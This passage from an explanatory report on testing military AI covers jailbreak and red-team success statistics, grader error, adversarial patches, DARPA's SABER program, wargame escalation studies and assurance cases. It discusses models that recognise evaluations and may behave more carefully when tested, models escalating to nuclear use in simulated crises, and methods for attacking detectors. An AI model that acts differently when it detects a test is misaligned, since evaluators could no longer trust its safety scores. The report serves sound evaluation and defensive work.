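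| Partial compliance | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |

The paper's headline success rate is 85%, which matches its 573 "findings" out of 674. Full and partial successes together make up only 62.5%, or 421, the same as the number of findings with medium severity or above. The other 152 findings had low severity, so they were apparently answers that the table counts as refusals.

The success rates by type of attack don't fit either, because no average of 100%, 100% and 96% can be 85%. They probably count a goal as achieved if any of several attacks on it worked. A buyer who reads "85%" or "100%" in a report like this one needs to know what the percentage is a share of.

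The study shows that one person can run a large, documented test in an afternoon without writing code. Even 401 jailbreaks are far too many for a model that handles sensitive work. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally evaluate whether the agent chooses attacks as well as an expert would, and they expect a complete assessment to take days.

### Errors by the grader

Most of these scores depend on a program that decides whether an answer is harmful or correct. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examines how unstable these evaluators are in automated scanners. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that a grading model can overestimate severity, for instance by scoring a hedged answer as a full jailbreak. Their platform lets people correct the model's scores.

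As with backdoor scans, false alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of attacks. The grader recognises 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The measured rate is

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067,

or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. A second model with a true rate of 4% would measure 8.4%, so it would look only slightly worse although it fails twice as often. If the grader were less easily confused by the second model's style and wrongly flagged only 2% of its harmless answers, that model would measure 5.5% and appear to be the safer one.

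People therefore need to label a sample of answers from each model, both flagged and unflagged. With the grader's two error rates, the agency can correct the result:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02.

The correction depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If that rate is really 6%, the same 6.7% implies a true rate of 0.8%. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, garak can report the precision and recall of its own detectors. These figures help, but they come from garak's test data and may not hold for military reports.

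### One attempt or a hundred

An attack that works in 1% of independent attempts sounds harmless. The chance that it works at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which for 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time, which has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. By default, garak sends each prompt only five times, which reduces that chance to 4.9%. Even if 300 attempts all fail, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the attack's success rate is below about 1%.

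The formula assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. But an average success rate of 1% can also mean that one prompt in a hundred always works and the rest never do, in which case an attacker would be certain to succeed by trying all hundred but would gain nothing by repeating one. The agency should therefore record results for each prompt separately and test with as many attempts as an enemy could make, which would be a thousand if the attack were on a web page that a thousand agents read.

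*Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* (Chouldechova and colleagues, 2025) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates are invalid because the studies measured different things. The wording of the instructions given to red-teamers also matters. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected instructions from 228 red-team exercises and methods, then ran a controlled experiment. They combined five real instruction templates with three kinds of harm and three levels of detail to make 45 versions. An attacking model wrote 100 attacks for each version and used them against five target models, for 22,500 attempts in total.

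Instructions that described the harm very broadly or very precisely produced more successful attacks than those in between. Examples raised the success rate, while explicit definitions of harm lowered it. The templates came from exercises for people, but the attackers in the experiment were models, so human red teams may respond differently. A contractor could still make a model look safer by giving the red team a definition of harm and no examples, so the agency should write the instructions itself and publish them with the score.

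### Models that know the answers, or know it is a test

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include the benchmark. This contamination is a much larger-scale form of the data leakage described earlier, and a buyer usually can't search the training data for it. Testers can check for it by rewriting the tasks with new place names, numbers and answers. If a model scores 88% on the original tasks but 74% on equally hard new ones, it has probably memorised some of the originals.

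Keeping the tasks secret is safer because developers cannot train on the test data. In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform for testing models on withheld data. According to NIST (2026), data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit models. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with their uncertainty, so data providers learn how leading models do on their tasks.

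NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* began with three tests and results from one model. The tests cover image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, and all are for models that handle both pictures and text. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and enough security for sensitive but unclassified operational data. NIST does not plan to include classified reports, so a military agency would have to copy the method on its own network. In its *FAQs*, NIST also warns users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

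NIST has drafted a four-stage method, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, for organisations that build their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that the public could comment on the draft until 6 October.

Secret test data don't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model achieved an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models have improved greatly since then, so testers should assume that current ones do better.

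If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, its score will overstate its safety in service. Military tests contain many clues, such as invented towns, map coordinates in the sea and messages marked "exercise" so that nobody mistakes them for real ones. To reduce these clues, the agency can build tasks from real patrol logs and run the agent through the interface it will have in the field. It can also feed the model recorded requests from actual use and check whether the model behaves as it did in the test.

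### People, AI and both together

Mystic Depot's harness has to show whether people working with AI do better than people or AI alone. Comparing a person alone with AI alone is fairly easy. Inspect's *Human Agent* mode gives a person the same task, sandbox and scorer as the model, and records the session. But the person works at a command line, which suits a programmer better than a drone operator.

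The combined condition can't be worked out from the other two. Suppose operators write a correct report 85% of the time and the model 80% of the time. When operators check the model's drafts, they fix 30% of the wrong ones and spoil 5% of the right ones. The team's accuracy is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82.

The team beats the model but does worse than the operators working alone. The team would match the operators working alone if its operators fixed 45% of the wrong drafts, and would reach 88% if they fixed 60%, so training operators to spot errors might help more than a better model. The agency should also measure time and workload, because a platoon might prefer 82% in two minutes to 85% in ten.

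Such differences take many trials to detect. With 200 reports in each condition, the margin of error on the difference between 82% and 85% is about 7 percentage points. Narrowing it to 3 points would take almost 1,200 reports per condition. At ten minutes a report, that is about 200 hours of work for each condition. No operator should see the same log twice, and the agency should assign logs to conditions at random.

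The request also calls for simulated network failures that testers can reproduce. A lost confirmation can be worse than a complete loss of connection. If the agent orders the drone to fly 500 metres north and the reply gets lost, the agent may repeat the order and send the drone a kilometre north. Standard network simulators can delay or drop messages between the agent and an imitation of the drone's software. The agency can then run the same mission with 0%, 5% and 20% of messages lost, using the same random sequence of losses for every vendor, and count duplicate orders as well as completed missions. Field exercises are needed to check whether the sequence resembles real jamming.

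### Wargames and escalation

Some military uses of language models have no correct answers to test against. Testers can't mark a model's advice to a headquarters in a crisis right or wrong, for example, but they can put the model in a wargame and record what it chooses.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested how five language models made decisions for nations in a simulation. In each game, copies of one model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Every day, each nation chose from 27 kinds of action, from waiting and negotiating to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios: one peaceful at the start, one with an invasion and one with a cyberattack. All five models escalated in some games, often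 in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, behaved among the most extremely.

That study had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have been more restrained. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in teams, with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The overall pattern of choices was similar, but the models could be more aggressive. Their choices also depended on which model was used and whether it first simulated a discussion among the players.

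*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games of nuclear crisis against one another, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them. With only 21 games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to almost 100%, and it applies only to games with the same rules and models. Payne designed the games around nuclear confrontation, so the difference between "rare" in 2024 and 95% in 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that models have become more warlike.

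None of the three studies tested a fielded military system or gave a model control of real weapons. The models may also have treated the games as fiction, where dramatic moves have no real consequences. The results are good evidence that a model's advice in a crisis can be aggressive and can change with the set-up, but they are a poor guide to how often a particular headquarters would receive such advice. To measure that, the headquarters' test office would have to run the model it actually uses, with the same instructions, through the same crisis dozens of times, vary the wording, and have its own officers play the same game. It would also need to test officers using the model's advice, since they would make the decisions.

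## How do testbeds move attacks from the laboratory to the field?

A headquarters can replay a crisis dozens of times, since a wargame needs only some officers and a computer. Testing whether a printed pattern hides a truck from the reconnaissance drone takes a truck, a drone, a crew, a range and a dry day. Test offices therefore try most attacks in cheaper testbeds and take only the promising ones outdoors. For the drone, there are four levels of testbed:

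| Level | What testers control | What it leaves out | Rough number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Every pixel of stored images | Printing, light, lens, flight and operator | Millions |
| Simulator | The positions of truck, sun and drone, and the drone's reaction to what it sees | Real materials, optics and clutter | Thousands |
| Hardware in the loop | What the real camera and onboard computer receive | Wind, dust, vibration and most of the crew's work | Hundreds |
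| Range exercise | The mission, the terrain and what the attackers may do | Other seasons and places, and the enemy's real knowledge | Dozens |

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the drone's camera and computer stay in a laboratory while a simulator supplies the scene, for example on a screen in front of the lens. The agency can then check whether the compressed network behaves like the original and produces its bounding boxes in time. However, an ordinary screen can't reproduce the brightness of sunlight on a wet tarpaulin.

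Only some conclusions carry over to the next level. If a pattern doesn't hide the truck even in software, where the attacker controls every pixel, it probably won't do so on the range, and the agency can drop it. A pattern that works in software is worth testing in the simulator, but it may fail there. The size of the effect usually changes from level to level, so a percentage measured in software is a poor predictor of the effect in the field. A good result in software also doesn't rule out problems that the software omits, such as glare or a jammed radio link.

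### GARD and Armory

Armory is a software testbed that came out of DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program, and CDAO later included it in JATIC. According to DARPA's *GARD*, defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and researchers often judged them by simple measures that might have little to do with security. GARD therefore tested defences in scenarios that specify the attacker, the target and the conditions.

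A test in Armory combines five parts:

- The scenario describes the task, the attacker's goal and knowledge, and the conditions of the attack.
- The model is the system under test.
- The attack often comes from IBM's ART library.
- The defence, which is optional, may filter the input or change the model.
- The metrics compare performance with and without the attack.

The tester names these parts in a configuration file, and Armory runs the test and saves the scores. One scenario in Armory's documentation involves a model that recognises people by their voices. The attacker may want to go unrecognised or to impersonate somebody else. The scenario assumes a perfect acoustic channel, so the altered recording reaches the model without the echo and noise of a real room. Because the documentation states this assumption, the next tester knows to check the effects of echo and noise with a loudspeaker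 and a microphone.

Armory's developers also published baseline results for scenes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The table combines results for undefended models from Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* and *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*. In each case, the attack was a patch.

| Task | Measure | Without attack | With attack |
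|---|---|---|---|
| Find objects | Mean average precision | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Follow one object | Overlap with the correct box | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Follow several objects, first attack | HOTA | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Follow several objects, second attack | HOTA | 0.55 | 0.32 |

HOTA is roughly the square root of the product of two scores, one for how well a tracker detects objects and one for how well it keeps track of which object is which. The second attack cut the detection score from 0.49 to 0.18 but the identity score only from 0.62 to 0.57, so the drop in HOTA came almost entirely from worse detection. A tester who ran only the first attack would have thought the tracker fairly robust.

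The developers then added a defence that compresses each image before the tracker receives it. Under the first attack, the defended tracker scored 0.34, compared with 0.48 for the undefended one. Without an attack, the defended tracker scored 0.42, so the defence alone lowered the score more than the attack alone did. Each tracking result comes from only 20 videos.

Google Research contributed a set of "test dummies" to GARD, defences that its researchers know to be broken, to help people learn how to test defences (DARPA, 2021). The drone's agency could use them to screen evaluators, since someone who can't break a dummy isn't ready to evaluate the contractor's defence. By March 2024, DARPA had transferred technology from GARD to CDAO (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024).

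Dioptra, NIST's open-source testbed, puts more emphasis on keeping records than Armory does. Testers assemble an experiment from plug-in components that, for example, load images, attack them and calculate a score. Dioptra saves a snapshot of the components and their settings, so another tester can repeat the experiment or change one part of it. Armory offers more ready-made threat scenarios, but Dioptra is useful to an office that has to explain two years later exactly what it ran. Neither testbed can show what happens to an adversarial pattern after printing.

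### From a rendered scene to a real object

A simulator lets the agency test a patterned roof panel from angles and distances for which it has no photographs:

1. The agency builds a three-dimensional model of a truck and chooses flight paths, altitudes and positions of the sun.
2. It renders every view twice, once with a plain panel on the roof and once with the patterned one.
3. It runs the detector on both sets. The simulator knows where the truck is, so nobody has to label the images.
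4. It compares how often the detector finds the truck, overall and for each angle, distance and light level.

The agency then makes both panels and repeats some of the views on a range. Suppose it gets these results:

| Testbed | Views | Found with plain panel | Found with patterned panel | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 500 | 465 | 190 | 59% |
| Range | 100 | 88 | 66 | 25% |

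The pattern has kept less than half of its effect. Without the plain panel as a control, the 12 trucks that the detector misses anyway would count as successes for the attack.

Published studies show that attacks can lose a little or a lot of their effectiveness outside the setting where they were designed. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers made a classifier report the wrong sign the researchers had chosen in 100% of laboratory photographs and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. In the same year, Athalye and colleagues designed patterns on rendered objects, then 3D-printed the objects and took 100 photographs of each. A classifier gave the intended wrong answer for 82% of the photographs of a turtle but only 59% of those of a baseball, though the researchers used the same method for both.

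The ranking of attacks by effectiveness can also change between software and the field. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had earlier photographed printouts of altered images and found that coarse changes made in a single step survived printing better than subtle ones refined over many steps. An agency that tests only its strongest software attack at the range may therefore miss the one that would have worked there.

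All three studies used classifiers. For object detectors, GARD released APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. APRICOT found that the patches could still make detectors report a chosen object when the attacker knew the detector, and sometimes when the attacker did not.

RAND, a US research organisation, judges that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. These attacks require detailed knowledge of the target, and the enemy often has cheaper and more effective alternatives. Combining several sensors reduces the risk further. For the drone, this suggests testing a camouflage net alongside any adversarial pattern, because the pattern adds little to the threat if the net hides the truck just as well.

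### Why DARPA started SABER

DARPA's SABER program tests the attacks outdoors. Its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), argues that laboratory studies often give attackers two unrealistic advantages: access to the model's weights and direct control of its input. In the field, an attacker first has to gain access to the system, and an adversarial pattern has to keep working as the light, weather, distance and viewing angle change. DARPA therefore treats laboratory results as an upper bound on how well these attacks work, and considers it an open question how close they come to that bound in practice.

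That is convincing for any single attack, but laboratory tests also leave out some of the attacker's opportunities. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the program's manager, Bastian (2025), marks eight weak points in the process of building and running a military AI system, including the scenery that ends up in the training data, the sensors, the data links, the databases and the model itself. A study that alters stored photographs covers very little of this. A given pattern may therefore work less well in the field than in the laboratory, while the complete system is easier to attack than the model alone.

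SABER looks for attacks that combine physical objects, adversarial AI, cyber operations and electronic warfare, such as interference with sensors. It covers models that classify or detect, and excludes generative AI. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the program targets ground and air systems that the military could deploy within one to three years.

Three technical teams take part:

- **Team 1** consists of companies and researchers. Several groups develop attack techniques, and one combines them into a common toolkit.
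- **Team 2**, the blue team, provides existing vehicles and drones and helps to run the experiments.
- **Team 3** comes from the government and from national and university-affiliated laboratories. It plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures their effects.

Teams 1 and 3 make up the red team, so Team 3 evaluates attacks that it carried out itself. It would help if someone outside the red team checked the scores.

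### Two exercises, eight experiments

SABER has a 24-month plan with four months of preparation, two exercises of nine months each and two months to wrap up. The exercises differ in what the red team attacks:

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous drone with rotors |
| Task | Cross terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
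| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, lidar and radar | Cameras and perhaps thermal imaging |
| Main measure | Average speed | Share of missions completed |
| Planned location | Seattle | West Point, New York |

Each exercise has experiments in months one, three, six and nine, each lasting at least seven days. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, which gives a baseline, and uses Team 1's new tools in the other three.

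The red team receives no passwords, model weights or hidden entry points in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will use several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", the most restricted. Comparing results across these levels could test DARPA's argument. If an attack slows the vehicle by 40% with white-box access and by 5% with hidden-box access, most of its effect depends on knowledge that an enemy may not have.

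The exercises also include the process that retrains the model. DARPA plans to test the effects of tampering with the training data, but it does not guarantee that the blue team will train on the red team's data, which is realistic because an enemy can't count on that either. A person supervises the vehicle or drone, and the red team's score depends partly on how the attack affects that person's decisions. The teams will also examine how easily the blue team could notice an attack.

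The design makes it hard to tell why the red team improves. By month nine, its members will have better tools, but they will also know the vehicle and terrain better. DARPA wants to know whether a team with the new tools does better than one without them. A fairer comparison would give some attackers only the original tools in the last experiment.

The vehicle may also change. One question in the FAQ assumes that it will come from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving program, and the answer doesn't correct this. According to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), RACER's developers can now retrain its model in a day instead of weeks. If the blue team retrains between experiments, testers should repeat an old attack on the new version before comparing scores.

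### What ARTE rewards

DARPA measures the red team's success with a single number, AI Red Team Effectiveness:

ARTE = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. If a vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 12 km/h under attack, P is 0.6. T and C are the time and cost of generating and delivering the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The weights θ add up to 1 and set how much each quantity matters. Lower values of P, T and C are better for the red team and give a higher ARTE.

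Suppose that all three weights are 1/3 and that the attack on the vehicle has T = 0.5 and C = 0.4. Its score is

ARTE = 1 / ((0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 3) = 1 / 0.5 = 2.

Now take a free, instant attack that has no effect, with P = 1 and T = C = 0. It scores

ARTE = 1 / ((1 + 0 + 0) / 3) = 3.

With equal weights, doing nothing beats slowing the vehicle by 40%. Weights of 0.8 for P and 0.1 each for T and C reverse the order:

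| Attack | Equal weights | Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Slows the vehicle by 40% | 2.00 | 1 / 0.57 = 1.75 |
| Does nothing | 3.00 | 1 / 0.80 = 1.25 |

In general, an attack scores higher than doing nothing only if

θP·(1 − P) > θT·T + θC·C.

The left side is the weighted damage and the right side is the weighted effort. If time and cost share the remaining weight equally, this attack scores higher than doing nothing when P's weight is above about 0.53. Whoever chooses the weights therefore decides whether ARTE favors high damage or low effort.

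The choice also affects DARPA's targets, which are 10%, 20% and 40% above the baseline in months three, six and nine. With equal weights and a baseline of 2, the final target is 2.8. The red team could reach it by cutting T from 0.5 to 0.27 and C from 0.4 to 0.2, without slowing the vehicle any more than before. Faster and cheaper attacks matter to a defender, but a reader who sees "40% more effective" would probably think the attack slows the vehicle more.

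DARPA left the weights open because it wants ARTE to show trade-offs between damage, time and cost, and the right balance depends on the operation. An enemy with a month to prepare cares less about time than one who meets the vehicle by surprise. The weights may therefore differ between the two exercises, and DARPA will decide how to scale time and cost only after each baseline experiment, so the vehicle's ARTE should not be compared with the drone's.

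For the drone, Bastian's slides list the mission failure rate as the measure under attack and the success rate as the normal one. Dividing failures by successes would make P rise and ARTE fall as the attack got stronger. The call for proposals avoids this by using the same measure in both halves of the ratio. The slides also call the inverse of the score a proxy for operational security risk, but the inverse falls as attacks get better, so a low value would mean a high risk.

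Week-long experiments allow few runs, which makes small improvements hard to detect. Suppose the drone completes 27 of 30 missions without an attack and 18 of 30 under attack. P is then 0.67, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.2. If T is 0.5, C is 0.4 and the weights are equal, the true ARTE could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 2.2, which is too wide a range to detect a 10% gain.

Publishing P, T and C separately, along with the number of runs, would be more informative. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics* recommends measuring an attack's effect as a function of the attacker's effort, for example the number of queries. For SABER, this could be a curve showing how much the vehicle slows down when attackers have one hour, one day or one week to prepare. An attacker who did nothing would then show zero damage for zero effort, and couldn't win.

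### The 2026 awards

DARPA planned to start SABER in early November 2025, but the known contracts came later. In February 2026, BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract and Lockheed Martin one worth $4.7 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). On 4 May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. The company, which also makes the NRTK toolkit, will develop physical attack techniques and take part in field tests.

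The competition drew 51 bids, and BAE's contract runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028 (HigherGov, 2026). If the program's 24 months match the contract's, the first exercise began in June 2026 and will end in February 2027, and the drone exercise will run from March to November 2027. Three of the eight experiments would then have taken place by the end of November 2026. This schedule is uncertain because Kitware's award has a later date.

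By early December 2026, DARPA had published no results from SABER. Participants in the exercises must hold at least a Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication. The agency intends to pass the program's methods to the Pentagon's operational test office, US Cyber Command and an Army office that simulates enemy threats, among others. These organisations may learn how well the attacks work long before the public does.

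SABER's red team will report the weaknesses it finds to the blue team, but DARPA has left defence outside the program's scope. Somebody else will have to pay for the fixes and for a second round of attacks to check them.

### Should AI red teams join cyber red teams?

Many of SABER's weak points, such as databases and data links, are familiar to cyber red teams, which break into computer systems with the owner's permission. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red-teaming should become a specialised part of cyber red-teaming. Their main reason is that attackers look for the easiest way into a system, whether through a model or ordinary software. Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination.

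A review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams found that the two fields mostly worked separately. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported agreeing on the terms of a test with the system's owner, scanning the system or exploiting its conventional software. For the drone, a cyber team might break into the ground station and ignore the detector, while an AI team might fool the detector but miss the ground station's default password.

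AI teams could adopt several practices from cyber teams. Before a test, a cyber team and the system's owner agree on rules of engagement, which cover what the team may attack, when it must stop and who has legal protection. Afterwards, the team follows established procedures for whom to tell about a weakness and when. Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its model. OpenAI fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness, which better coordination might have prevented.

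Cyber teams would learn to handle weaknesses that nobody can fully patch, such as a classifier's errors on altered images. For these, a team's report has to recommend other protection, such as a second sensor or a limit on what the system may do by itself. Cybersecurity specialists have some experience with this, since Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, also has no complete fix.

Opponents of a merger with cybersecurity consider AI too different from other software. Some want separate centres for reporting AI weaknesses and separate reward schemes for finding them. They fear that a merger would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers exploit AI and other software together, even if the two differ in kind.

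Cyber and AI red teams could both lose something if they merged. A cyber team can often demonstrate a weakness by breaking in once, whereas an AI team needs many trials to show that a pattern hides 25% of trucks at one angle and none at another. If a joint team recorded this as a single "vulnerability", the agency would lose the numbers it needs. AI red teams also look for harm that involves no intruder, such as an operator trusting the detection boxes too much, and a joint team focused on break-ins could easily neglect that work. Cyber teams would have to spend scarce time on repeated trials and on weaknesses they can't fix. Majumdar and colleagues suggest working on two levels, one covering the whole system throughout its life and the other covering the model. A joint team could divide its work this way and keep specialists for each part.

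SABER's red team resembles a cyber red team but specialises in AI, according to a DARPA video in Tech Briefs' *Meet SABER*. The team may break into a computer to steal the model's weights or corrupt its input, but it may not take over the vehicle's steering directly. This rule isolates the risk that comes from the AI, but it also stops the team from taking the easiest route, which a real enemy would take. A commander who wants to know how safe the vehicle is needs another run in which the team may attack any part of it. If the attackers ignore the AI in that run and jam the radio instead, the money for the next improvement should probably go to the radio.

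## How do test results become evidence for a decision to field?

In the test agency's tests, the drone's detector finds 93% of vehicles in clear air and 78% in haze, and a patterned panel reduces its detections on the range by a quarter. Suppose a backdoor scan also found nothing. The officer who decides whether to field the drone can't just add these results up. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from the UK government's digital office, separates three steps: testing produces evidence, evaluation interprets it in context, and assurance gives people confidence.

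### Building an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to evidence through smaller claims. Powell and Oswald (2024) make it the central document in their model for UK national security, where it contains the evidence on whether an AI system is suitable for deployment. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes a similar process for US defence, in which teams prepare and establish the case, then maintain it while the system is in use.

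To write one, the agency starts with the claim that the officer cares about and asks what would have to be true for it to hold. It repeats the question until each claim is small enough to test. The drone's main claim could be that a reconnaissance platoon can rely on it to find vehicles by day, in visibility of at least 8 km, from 100 to 400 metres above farmland and small towns. A short case would look like this:

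| Sub-claim | Tools that supply the evidence | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The test images are sound | Checks for duplicates, wrong labels and gaps | Links to conditions that nobody recorded |
| The detector finds 90% of vehicles with at most one false alarm a minute | Performance tests, haze sweeps, real flights | Untested combinations of conditions |
| Operators act on correct boxes and doubt wrong ones | Calibration measurements, trials with operators, exercises | Behaviour of tired crews in combat |
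| An enemy can't reliably hide vehicles from the drone | Attack libraries, verifiers, backdoor scanners, range trials | Attacks and triggers that nobody thought of |
| The drones in service match the tested one and still work | File fingerprints, version records, monitoring | Changes between two checks |

The sub-claims depend on one another. If someone discovers that a third of the test images are near-copies of training images, the test results no longer support the claim of 90% recall, even though the detector hasn't changed. Writing the argument down makes it easier to see which other claims such a problem affects.

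The claim that the system can withstand enemy attacks remains the weakest. More flights can narrow the uncertainty about recall in ordinary conditions, but no number of failed attacks can show that the next one will fail. The agency can at least avoid overstating the claim by limiting it to the attacks in its threat model. It can then address the remaining risk with a rule for users, for example that an empty screen never proves that a road is clear.

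Assurance cases also have weaknesses. Powell and Oswald warn that assurance can turn into rubber-stamping if the buyer doesn't scrutinise the supplier's material. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on workshops with industry and regulators, adds that two auditors may judge the same case differently, and that auditing one takes expertise in both safety and data science. Suppliers could also hide the details of their part of the argument to protect their intellectual property. For the drone, that might leave the agency with only the contractor's word about the training data. A second team assigned to refute the case would help prevent rubber-stamping, but it wouldn't give the agency access to what the supplier withholds.

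### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the specification also allows the detector to freeze on no more than 1% of flights. The agency flies 300 times and the detector never freezes. If the true failure rate is p and the flights are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

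A detector that freezes on more than 1% of flights would have less than a 5% chance of getting through all 300 test flights without freezing. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is 3/n.

| Flights | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
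| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

An agency that can afford only a few dozen flights therefore can't show that the failure rate is 1% or lower, however well they go. If one flight fails, it would need about 470 flights in total. It should set the number of flights in advance, because testers who keep flying until the result looks good will pass too many bad detectors.

Images are a bigger problem than flights, because images from one flight are not independent. They share the same trucks, light, fields and camera, and if the lens is dirty, all of them suffer. Survey statisticians correct for this with

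effective number of images = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of images, m the number from each flight, and ρ the correlation between results from the same flight, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Take 2,000 images with one vehicle each, a recall of 93% and a modest ρ of 0.1:

| Flights | Images per flight | Effective number of images | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 96 | 5.1 points |
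| 50 | 40 | 408 | 2.5 points |
| 200 | 10 | 1,053 | 1.5 points |

The usual formula, which ignores ρ, gives 1.1 points in all three cases. With ten flights, the true recall could be anywhere from 88% to 98%, so the agency can't tell whether the detector meets the 90% requirement. Labelling more images from the same ten flights would hardly help. The agency can estimate ρ from how much recall varies between flights.

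### A range is not the battlefield

Even a perfect sample from a test range describes only that range. Suppose the detector finds 96% of vehicles in open fields and 75% at the edges of woods. On the range, 85% of the vehicles stand in the open, so overall recall is 0.85 × 96% + 0.15 × 75% ≈ 93%. In a war, crews hide their vehicles. If 60% of the vehicles are at the edges of woods, the same detector's overall recall is 0.4 × 96% + 0.6 × 75% ≈ 83%, well below the requirement. The agency should report recall for each condition so that a commander can recalculate overall recall for the terrain ahead.

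That calculation works only for tested conditions. The Department of Defense considers good outcomes insufficient evidence for untested ones, because tests cover too few situations. Testers also have to find out whether the system reached its answers for valid reasons. If the detector recognises trucks by their shadows, a perfect score at noon is poor evidence that it will work on a cloudy day.

### Spreading trials over conditions

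Design of experiments is the branch of statistics that decides which conditions to combine in which trial. Say the agency can afford 40 flights and wants to know how altitude, light, background and movement affect recall. With two settings each, there are 16 combinations, but eight well-chosen ones go a long way:

| Altitude | Light | Background | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Noon | Fields | Parked |
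| 400 m | Noon | Fields | Moving |
| 100 m | Evening | Fields | Moving |
| 400 m | Evening | Fields | Parked |
| 100 m | Noon | Town | Moving |
| 400 m | Noon | Town | Parked |
| 100 m | Evening | Town | Parked |
| 400 m | Evening | Town | Moving |

Every setting appears in four rows, and every pair of settings in two. At five flights per row, the agency can compare 20 flights at 400 metres with 20 at 100 metres, and light, background and movement are balanced across the two groups. The same 40 flights also give a 20-against-20 comparison for each of the other three factors. If the agency instead started from one baseline and changed one factor at a time, it would have five test conditions with eight flights each, so every comparison would be eight flights against eight.

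This plan needs fewer flights, but it makes an extra loss from combining high altitude with evening light look exactly like an extra effect of combining towns with moving vehicles. The agency would need more flights to tell them apart. It should also fly the rows in random order, because if all the high flights take place on a windy afternoon, it can't separate the effect of altitude from the effect of wind.

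Learned models can fail under conditions that fall between the tested ones, so the Department of Defense expects testers of AI to need more closely spaced test points and a wider range of conditions than standard plans provide. It suggests prioritizing edge cases and conditions with little training data. It also describes sequential tests, in which each result determines the next trial. The agency could use the 40 flights to estimate ordinary performance, then fly ten more under conditions close to those in the row with the worst results.

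### What the Pentagon's guidebook asks of testers

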